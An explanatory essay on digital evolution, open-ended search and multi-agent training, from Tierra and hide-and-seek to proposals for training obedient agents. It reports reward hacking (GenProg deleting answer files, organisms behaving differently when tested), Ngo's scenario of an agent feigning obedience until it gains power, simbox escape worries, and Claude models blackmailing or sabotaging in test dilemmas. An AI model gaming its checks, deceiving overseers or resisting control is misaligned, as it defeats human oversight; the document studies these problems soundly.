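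In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, which died out among them. A parasite of 51 instructions later got round this resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and loaded the hyper-parasite's position and length into it, so that from then on the processor copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

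The survivors were closely related. Programs of 61 instructions appeared among them that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each needed a neighbour to pass on a jump in the code. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions got between these neighbours and captured the jumps. The sequence took about a billion instructions. In another run, after 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one. Human programmers use the same technique, "unrolling the loop", to save time.

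Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but according to Lehman and colleagues, complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. "Innovation was the surprising thing," Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger. The Messenger also reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

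Ray made the parasites possible by allowing programs to run one another's code, though he did not design them. He also decided how processor time depended on a program's length. Giving every program equal time favours short ones. When he gave longer programs more time per instruction, programs generally grew, and in one run they passed 23,000 instructions.

Tierra's creator, Ray, wanted it to produce things he had not preconceived, and it did. He also wanted open-ended evolution, but whether Tierra achieved it is more doubtful. Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs in 2003 and saw no growth. Mark Bedau and others had already concluded in 1997, from a similar system without parasites, that such simulations lack the continuing innovation of natural evolution.

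Ray built Tierra as a simulated computer with its own machine language, so that whatever evolved there would be only data to the real computer and could not spread as a virus would. He considered this the most urgent reason for not using a real machine's language.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether such programs would arise from random code alone. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a loop. All other bytes do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program, and split it again. The code could overwrite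 itself, so both halves could change.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues simulated a soup of programs that began as random bytes, with no reward for copying. Self-copying programs still took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of runs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses to a far smaller size than random bytes.

They then checked whether self-copiers present by chance in the starting code could explain the result. Self-copiers took over in only three of 1,000 runs lasting 128 epochs. When they planted one handwritten self-copier, a takeover happened in 22 per cent of runs of that length. Self-copiers also took over in about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed order of pairings. They concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

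Two of the same researchers later revised that explanation. Compression reveals a self-copier only after it has spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that puts a program through five rounds of copying beside random code and checks whether most of its bytes survive. This let them count how many programs each method goes through before the first self-copier appears:

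| Source of the programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interaction writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Plain random sampling is about six times slower than interaction, but sampling with a better mix of bytes is much faster. The comparison slightly favours random sampling, since the researchers used their knowledge of BFF to choose the last two mixes. The value 64, for instance, helps to set the two pointers exactly one program apart. Still, interaction does not seem to be an unusually good way to find self-copiers, although it lets them spread. When Knierim and colleagues cancelled the interactions that joined copied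 pieces into more complex ones, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

Whether self-copiers take over also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no takeovers after billions of executions. A self-copier they inserted by hand could take over, but the shortest they wrote was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. They suspect that this length largely explains the lack of takeovers, though they have no general theory of which languages will produce self-copiers.

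### Scores that rewarded something else

A written score gives the researcher more control over the direction of evolution, but organisms that score highly may not do what the researcher intended.

In 1994 Karl Sims wanted to evolve creatures that could move across land. Their bodies were connected blocks, with joints driven by simple neural networks. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and speed gained by falling counted the same as speed gained by walking. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before he began measuring.

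Peter Krcah had trouble evolving simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, but some scored well by being tall and standing still. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Soon some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better than before. They had a heavy "head" on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air. The scores looked like a success, and Krcah discovered the problem only when he watched the creatures move. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third version of the score.

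GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, GenProg was meant to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with the correct answers stored in a set of files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the test worked, it and all its competitors then received perfect scores. The researchers had to change the scoring or forbid certain actions before they got working repairs.

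Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a simulation descended from Tierra. Programs in Avida that perform certain calculations get more processor time and so reproduce faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, without the complication of their also reproducing faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

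Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. These mutants passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment, but this only partly worked, because some organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from them in the main environment. Ofria finally dropped the separate test. He instead tracked reproduction rates in the main environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

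The procedure deleted mutants that were fast in the test and spared those that were fast only elsewhere, so it selected for organisms that behaved differently in the test. The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested. Anyone who tests learning agents in a simulated world before releasing them has to consider that the agents may also behave differently after release.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They did not ask for experiments that went as planned, so these stories do not show how often digital evolution goes wrong. In their judgement as practitioners, the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between the intended and the actual target. They suggest a survey to measure how common surprise is.

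Some of the surprises were welcome. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so even the best were expected to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end and got a perfect score. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a large stock of gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, and assumed that walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible. The evolved robot did it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

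The elbow-walking robot exploited the wording of its task just as Sims's falling creatures did. Cully's team was pleased because it wanted unusual ways of moving, whereas Sims wanted a particular kind of movement. The step counter is harder to classify because its fixed count is an elegant answer for that trail but would presumably fail on a longer one. Its value depends on whether the designer wanted an organism for one trail or for any trail.

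### Searches without an end

Some researchers want evolution, or another kind of search, to produce new things indefinitely. This is called open-ended search, and its most ambitious supporters hope it will invent new forms of AI.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why open-ended search is hard to steer. The designer has an ideal objective, such as useful and harmless inventions. The program applies explicit incentives, such as surviving and reproducing, which are usually only a guess about what will lead to that objective. If the search produces agents that learn, they also have their own incentives. The paper develops the example of biological evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans who want food and sex. Those desires used to serve reproduction fairly well, but people now use contraception, and in rich countries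 more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

Much AI safety research treats it as a failure when agents depart from the incentives that produced them. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people also benefit greatly from such departures, since justice, art and intellectual curiosity might not survive in a society devoted entirely to reproduction. A designer may therefore want agents to go beyond their original incentives, but cannot easily ensure that the results are good.

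Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control by comparing two societies trying to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. In the second, a central agency decides what they study and share, and progress suffers. No one yet knows whether a middle course could give most of the benefit at little risk. The evidence from nature is mixed. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great damage and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and instead propose experiments, such as running a search for a while, splitting it into several copies with different random numbers, and measuring how far the copies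 drift apart.

### What novelty implies about safety

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that safety work must come before anyone deploys open-ended AI agents. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, in which an observer watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let L(s, t) be the observer's expected error in predicting the product at time t after seeing everything up to time s. In this slightly simplified notation, an open-ended system meets two conditions.

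Novelty: for all s < t, there is a later time u > t with L(s, u) > L(s, t).

Learnability: for all s < t < u, L(t, u) < L(s, u).

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning will always meet a later product that is harder to predict than a given earlier one. The second means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting later products. Random noise fails the second because watching more of it does not make it easier to predict.

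For safety, Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm. Let R(s, t) be the harm that the observer at time s expects from the product of time t, and let ε be the highest acceptable level. Certification fails over time if there are times s < t < u with

R(s, t) ≤ ε and R(s, u) > ε.

A certificate for a system's current products does not cover its later ones, which might not pass.

That much is sound, but the definitions do not imply that a dangerous product will ever appear. A system that composes ever stranger melodies, none of which can hurt anyone, can satisfy both conditions forever while R stays at zero. To conclude that certification will fail, one has to assume that some of the less predictable products are also harmful. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their parallel formula about alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone".

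Even the loss of predictability may be mild. The novelty condition requires prediction error to increase again and again, but not by any minimum amount, so the error could approach a ceiling without reaching it. Learnability gives some support to repeated inspection, because an inspector who keeps watching predicts better than one who looked only at the start, but it does not guarantee that the inspector learns quickly enough to catch the first harmful product.

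The further assumption about harm is plausible for an agent that can send messages, run code or design molecules, but much less plausible for programs sealed inside a simulated computer like Ray's. This difference also weakens the paper's claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two always worsens the third. A program that composes melodies can become faster and more inventive without becoming more dangerous. Sheth and colleagues do accept weaker safety guarantees in art and games, and reserve their strictest advice for fields where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

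For those fields they suggest keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe, limiting the increase in complexity from one product to the next, and evaluating the system continuously. They also consider whether interacting agents may settle into cooperation without outside control, and answer that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long, loosely constrained run, where collective behaviour can also make failures worse.

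### Language models as a source of mutations

Most random changes to ordinary code break it, so Ray designed a special language for Tierra. Language models can propose changes that are likely to work, and researchers now use them to evolve ordinary software.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that evolves by rewriting its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues rely on tests. They began with one simple coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each iteration, an agent from an archive of earlier versions examines the record of its test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code. The new version then takes a programming test. It joins the archive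 if it can still edit code, even if it scores poorly, because a weak version may have better descendants.

After 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents had acquired several improvements, including better editing tools and a way of reviewing their own solutions. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge their key assumption that a higher test score means better programming, and that better programming means better self-improvement. But GenProg's score was also a count of tests passed, and it rewarded an empty list. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in an isolated environment under human oversight, and the agents could not change the rules for selection or for the archive.

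*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed test with a growing list of opponents. The opponents come from Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs, called warriors, share one memory and try to make each other crash. A language model writes and modifies the warriors. Each round searches for a warrior that performs well against the champions of all earlier rounds, and the winner joins the list.

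With only one round, the method produced specialists that together beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-written warriors, though a single specialist typically beat only about 28 per cent. Over more rounds the champions became more general and did better against human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. Independent runs also became more alike in behaviour, though nobody had asked for a common strategy. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

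They also tested whether they could predict a warrior's success without running it. A simple statistical model that used only the program's text accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how general the warriors were, so generality is partly predictable from the code, even in a game where a small change to the code can reverse the result.

The convergence suits someone who wants a strong warrior better than someone who wants endless variety. Each new champion joins a longer list of opponents, so it changes the target less than the previous one did, and the pressure towards new strategies weakens over successive rounds.

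## Hide-and-seek: tool use that no reward asked for

In Core War, a champion stops changing once it joins the list of opponents. When both sides keep learning, every improvement by one side changes the problem the other has to solve. In 2019 OpenAI used this kind of competition to see whether agents rewarded only for hiding and seeking would learn to use tools.

### The arena and the reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of one to three agents each in a simulated arena with realistic physics. Each game has a new random layout of fixed walls, rooms, movable boxes and ramps. Some boxes are long enough to serve as walls. Agents can move, turn, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

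A game lasts 240 steps. Nobody scores during the first 96, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents also get a penalty for going too far outside the play area. The reward does not depend on touching a box or a ramp.

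The agents start by moving at random and improve through reinforcement learning as they play against each other. Each agent acts only on what it can see and remember. During training, a separate part of the program estimates how much reward is still to come, and OpenAI let this part use information about objects and agents hidden from the agent. The estimate helps identify which actions were useful, but the agents play without it.

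The designers hoped for increasingly complex tool use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, they predicted that agents would hide, chase and build forts.

### Six strategies

The agents went through six strategies, each a response to the one before:

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared | What it meant for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training | Hiders in the open are easy to see |
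| Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | 25 million | Seekers can no longer see or reach them |
| Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and climb in | 100 million | A shelter is unsafe if a ramp is within reach |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million | Seekers have no ramp beside the shelter |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | 380 to 390 million | Any unlocked box is a danger |
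| Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can move | 458 million | Seekers found no answer |

To surf, a seeker pushes a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, and the box moves with it. From up there it can see over the walls of a shelter.

In the first 25 million games, ramps were of little use to seekers because there were no shelters to climb into. Once hiders had built some, a seeker that happened to push a ramp against one scored higher, and training made that behaviour more common. Ramps became useful because the hiders' behaviour had changed, while the reward stayed the same.

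*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto from the AI company DeepMind, calls such a sequence an autocurriculum, because the learners create challenges for one another by adapting, instead of a teacher choosing them. The paper illustrates the idea with the board game Go. A lone player trying to surround as much of the board as possible only has to put stones along the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing stones in the way, there is enough to learn that the game has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

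An autocurriculum may also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, once a population learns to play paper, the best response is scissors, then rock, then paper again. Forgetting can cause the same cycle, because an old strategy becomes useful again when opponents no longer remember how to beat it. Successful training programs therefore usually include a wide range of earlier opponents.

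In hide-and-seek, about 270 million games passed between the fourth strategy and the fifth. Quanta Magazine reports that the team suspected no more strategies would appear. If they had stopped at 200 million games, they would have reported four strategies, none of which had surprised them, and missed surfing. The whole experiment ended after nearly 500 million games in five days, according to the news site Inverse, so we don't know whether the seekers would eventually have found a response to the locked boxes.

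### Flaws in the physics

The first versions of the arena had no outer boundary. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, the hiders used their head start to pick up a movable wall. They then ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and always won. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

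The agents later found other flaws. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the outer wall and out of the game. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The technology site Packt Hub lists this launch among the surprises.

Surfing also depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the program allows this even when the agent is off the ground. Bowen Baker, who led the project, told Quanta that the team had not expected surfing and found it exciting. Dharna and colleagues call it the exploitation of a bug, and write that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a human player might try. As with the evolved robot that walked on its elbows, whether surfing counts as a success depends on the goal, and "complex tool use" does not specify that the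 tools must work as they would in reality.

The hiders could counter surfing by locking the boxes, which became the sixth strategy. But the seekers could not learn to counter endless flight, because nothing they tried improved their score. The sequence of strategies could not continue until people changed the arena.

### Changing the set-up

The designers tested how far the six strategies depended on details such as the batch size, which is the amount of experience the program collects before it adjusts the agents' behaviour. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps in the number of games allowed. With batches of 32,000 or more, they did. Larger batches also shortened the training time considerably, though the agents needed about the same number of games. The batch size is not part of the rules of hide-and-seek, but it determined whether the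 hiders learned to defend themselves against ramps within the games allowed.

Fewer of the strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation between games. In a simpler arena with one room in a corner, the agents still developed the first four strategies in a slightly different form. The hiders blocked the doorways with boxes, the seekers used a ramp to get over the wall, and the hiders then took the ramp into the room before blocking the doorways.

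In another experiment, the designers kept the arena but removed the competition. They rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in, a method called count-based exploration. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose and did not build shelters. The more information the program used to decide whether a situation was new, the less the agents did with the objects. Tool use therefore required opponents who made it worthwhile, as well as boxes and ramps.

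Few groups could do many runs of this length in 2019. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* describes a rebuilt version of the environment that runs at over 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, 458 million games would take about 16 hours, excluding learning time. Researchers can now repeat the experiment enough times to check whether the sequence of six is typical.

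### Five tests outside the game

OpenAI also wanted to know whether the agents had acquired skills that they could use elsewhere. It gave them five new tasks:

1. Watch objects move out of sight and count them.
2. Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point.
3. Lock several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover.
4. Move boxes onto marked places.
5. Build a shelter around an object.

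The designers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with agents trained from scratch and with agents from the count-based experiment. On three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and reached a higher reward than either group, though the advantage was modest. The exceptions were counting and, oddly, building a shelter, which they had practised for hundreds of millions of games.

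OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were "entangled". An agent could place a box precisely when hiding from seekers, but could not separate that skill from the rest of the game and apply it to a new task without much practice. In Quanta's article, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to produce the human ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The five tests suggest that the experiment mostly fitted agents to one niche.

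### Gathering and Wolfpack

In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, had already studied two games in which agents could also do well together. They wanted to explain how conflict arises, so neither peace nor aggression would have counted as a failure.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, but while one agent is out, the other has the apples to itself. The researchers measured aggression by how often the agents fired.

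In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal. When a wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The measure here was how many wolves were present at a capture.

The same kind of learning agent became more or less cooperative depending on the numbers chosen:

| Change | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
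| Apples grow back more slowly | More aggression | Does not apply |
| Agents that are hit stay out longer | More aggression | Does not apply |
| Larger bonus for hunting together | Does not apply | More joint hunting |
| Larger capture radius | Does not apply | More joint hunting |
| Agents give more weight to later rewards | More aggression | More lone hunting |
| Agents learn from a larger store of experience | Less aggression | More joint hunting |
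| Agents have larger neural networks | More aggression | More joint hunting |

An agent that fires its beam at a rival gives up time now for apples later, so agents that value the future more are more aggressive. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival gains nothing, and even agents that value the future highly stay peaceful. Experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

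The network's size has opposite effects in the two games because a larger network can learn the harder skill, which is aggression in one game and cooperation in the other. In the apple-picking game, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, which takes little attention to the other agent. In Wolfpack, coordinating is harder than hunting alone.

Simpler models of conflict miss this difference. They reduce a situation to one choice, cooperate or defect, with four payoffs: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The situation is a social dilemma if

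R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

Agents have a motive to defect out of greed when T > R, and out of fear when P > S. Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs by pairing agents trained in peaceful conditions with agents trained in aggressive ones. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had both motives, which makes them Prisoner's Dilemmas. P exceeds S there because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the payoffs alone can't be used to predict that a larger network makes agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

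### Players that already know about ramps

*AgentGarten (2026)* repeats hide-and-seek with agents that run on a pretrained model. One hider arranges the scene and then hands over to one seeker. The agents see only generated video from their own viewpoint, receive no coordinates, and act by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and adds lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. The hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within 50 games). In one game a seeker's leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

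The paper's abstract describes this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency over the millions of games that conventional training needed, but its main text contains a warning against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. OpenAI's agents started with random networks, whereas the newer ones already had general knowledge of tools from their training data, which may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. The newer agents had to learn how to use a ramp but didn't have to discover the idea. The result also comes from a single recorded run, so it is weak evidence of how reliably these strategies appear.

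Researchers also train language models through self-play, in which a model improves by competing with versions of itself. *SPADE* (2026) points out that this is harder than in a board game because rewards are rare and the "environment" is open-ended language. A strategy the opponent can't counter can still spoil the contest, as the hiders' endless flight did. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker writes requests intended to draw harmful replies from a defender. If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything, so the designers include harmless requests that look similar, such as one for a program that reads public government files.

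*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) relies less on competition to produce variety than OpenAI's hide-and-seek did. A language model writes the programs for both sides, and its prompt includes similar existing programs and an instruction not to write anything like them. The hiders had no such instruction and changed their behaviour only when the seekers defeated it.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case where competition failed to work as intended in a training method with three learning agents. An adversary makes a task harder or easier for the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, and is rewarded when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. The designers wanted it to test both fairly, but it learned to help the antagonist and obstruct the protagonist. The researchers could not fully establish how it told them apart.

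The newest agents in games like Gathering are language models, and the designer can state their objective in the prompt. In an apple-harvesting game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), each of five agents is told in its prompt that only its own points count. An agent that is hit loses 12 steps. An eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so the agents can ruin their own supply. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues compared three language models in social dilemmas and found large differences in how well each model's agents did together. When agents copied whichever strategies earned most, larger groups ended up mostly selfish, and everyone did poorly.

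Models also differ in how well they perform tasks and how well they work together. *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* tested 13 language models, without further training, in teams that had to survive by exploring, trading and fighting. The models averaged about 6 per cent of the maximum reward. On the hardest coordination tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5 per cent, while agents trained in that world for a billion steps scored 17.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 did well on the basic tasks but much worse at coordination.

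### Steering through the environment

OpenAI's designers got agents to build shelters and climb ramps without rewarding either. They supplied the objects, gave the hiders time to use them, and set up a contest in which using them helped agents win. This approach is attractive when the desired behaviour is hard to describe in a reward, and some researchers hope to train obedient agents in simulated worlds in a similar way. But the designers did not choose which uses would help. Agents could push themselves while off the ground, grab a box they were standing on, and climb a ramp that their opponents had locked. Each of these rules looks harmless, but together they let agents surf on boxes.

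Changing the environment is a more dependable way to stop a known behaviour than to obtain a wanted one. A boundary around the arena stopped agents from fleeing endlessly, and plentiful apples in Gathering remove the reason to fire. To obtain a new behaviour, the designers also needed suitable opponents, enough variety, a large enough batch and, for surfing, more than 380 million games. They also can't assume that a change will work the same way elsewhere, since a larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

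Language-model agents also have habits from their training, so a designer who adjusts the supply of apples until one model's agents live peacefully has to repeat the test after switching to another model.

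## Proposals to train obedient agents in simulated worlds

OpenAI designed the hide-and-seek arena so that using tools helped agents win, and the agents learned to use them. Some researchers want to shape agents' character in the same way. They would build a simulated world where agents succeed by being obedient or kind, let them learn there, and then put them to work outside it. Two such proposals, both posted on online AI safety forums, concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person.

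### Ngo's worlds where obedience pays

In *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo (2020) considered it plausible that AGI would arise from an autocurriculum, with many agents learning together in a large virtual world. He predicted that the reward would not directly encourage the agents' most interesting behaviour. If agents were rewarded for gathering virtual food, for example, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways of communicating or form coalitions to get more of it than their rivals. Researchers would care about these skills rather than the food, but food is much easier to count and reward.

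This makes supervision difficult. Supervisors normally reward an agent for doing a task well, but in a world that exists only to develop general skills, it is unclear what counts as good behaviour. An agent that takes another agent's virtual food harms no person and may be learning something useful.

Ngo was more concerned about what the agents would come to want. Gathering resources helps in almost any competitive world, so the agents might start to pursue resources for their own sake. If a company then gave an agent a little extra training to work as a chief executive, the agent could either drop that goal or realise that the best way to gather resources in the long run is to act obediently until it has more power. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one further inference, while the first requires removing a goal that long training has reinforced.

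He therefore wanted to shape the agents' motives during the long first phase of training. One way is to put human instructions into the virtual world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that obeying them is the only reliable way to get rewards.

In a follow-up post in September 2020, Ngo proposed changing the structure of the world as well. His main example divides the work between two agents:

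1. A planner receives detailed instructions, in ordinary language, for a task too complicated to do alone.
2. A worker does not see the instructions and receives only short commands and feedback from the planner.
3. Both get the same reward.
4. The instructions change partway through, so the worker has to keep listening.
5. Each worker serves many different planners, so it does not just adapt to one.

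Whether training favours obedience depends on what each agent can see, even when the reward is the same. Suppose a planner tells a worker which of four doors has food behind it, and only the worker can open the doors. If only the planner can see the food, a worker that obeys always finds it, and one that guesses finds it a quarter of the time. If the worker can see the food too, and the planner names the wrong door one time in ten, the worker does best by ignoring the planner, so training favours independence.

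Ngo suggested two further changes. Designers could have agents learn most of what they know from one another, which would give them a reason to listen. They could also set tasks that need large-scale coordination, where other agents might learn to detect and punish disobedience.

He drew inspiration from the evolution of human altruism, which can spread when cooperative individuals meet one another more often than by chance. He thought that people would have become more altruistic if they could have observed each other's brains directly. He offered such examples only to guide intuition, and described his training scheme as a bet that might not work. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, which followed in January 2021, he listed multi-agent training as one of the most likely ways to build AGI and also one of the most dangerous, though he did not believe all eight claims as stated.

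The strongest AI models now start by learning from an enormous amount of human text rather than by competing in a virtual world. Ngo's question still applies to them, because developers then train them on simulated tasks and hope that the resulting character will last.

### Cannell's closed worlds

While Ngo relied on the world to produce the right motives, Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes building agents with an improved version of human empathy and using simulated worlds to test whether it works. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Such an agent would learn what others value and help them get it, or try to increase their empowerment, roughly their ability to shape their own future.

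A "simbox" is a simulation sandbox, a closed world whose inhabitants do not know that they are simulated. Developers would use measurable tests of alignment inside such worlds to improve their designs over many rounds, as engineers do with other technology. The agents' ignorance is supposed to make the tests safe and informative. An agent that does not know about an outside world cannot plan to reach it and has no reason to fake good behaviour for observers there. One test raised in the forum discussion is to let an agent conquer its world and see what it does once nobody there can force it to behave.

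In the same discussion, one reader worried that a world realistic enough to test alignment might also be realistic enough for an agent to learn how to break out. Another concern was that nobody would supply enough computing power. A third was the wide variety of possible dangers. The reply to this was that a simbox tests alignment and need not simulate every threat, because an agent that is aligned in general will behave well whatever the threat. That may be true, but the developers still have to establish from an agent's behaviour in a few worlds that it is aligned in general.

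### From simulated masters to human ones

Ngo worried that agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not want to obey humans, who are very different. He suggested training them in many different worlds, including some designed to expose failures and some with human participants, though he expected human time to be too expensive for more than a small share of training. He also hoped that the idea of obedience would carry over to new situations unusually easily, because it builds on other ideas that agents may need anyway when they learn together.

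Anthropic has measured how far trained behaviour carries over in its Claude language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional dilemmas that gave them the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. Training amounts are given in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often single words.

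| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the AI's answers | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

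The advice conversations resembled the test least, because in them the model only talked to a person who had to decide, while in the test the model itself could act. Yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best on a separate, broader check for misconduct.

Training on cases like the test carried over less well to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per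 cent, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

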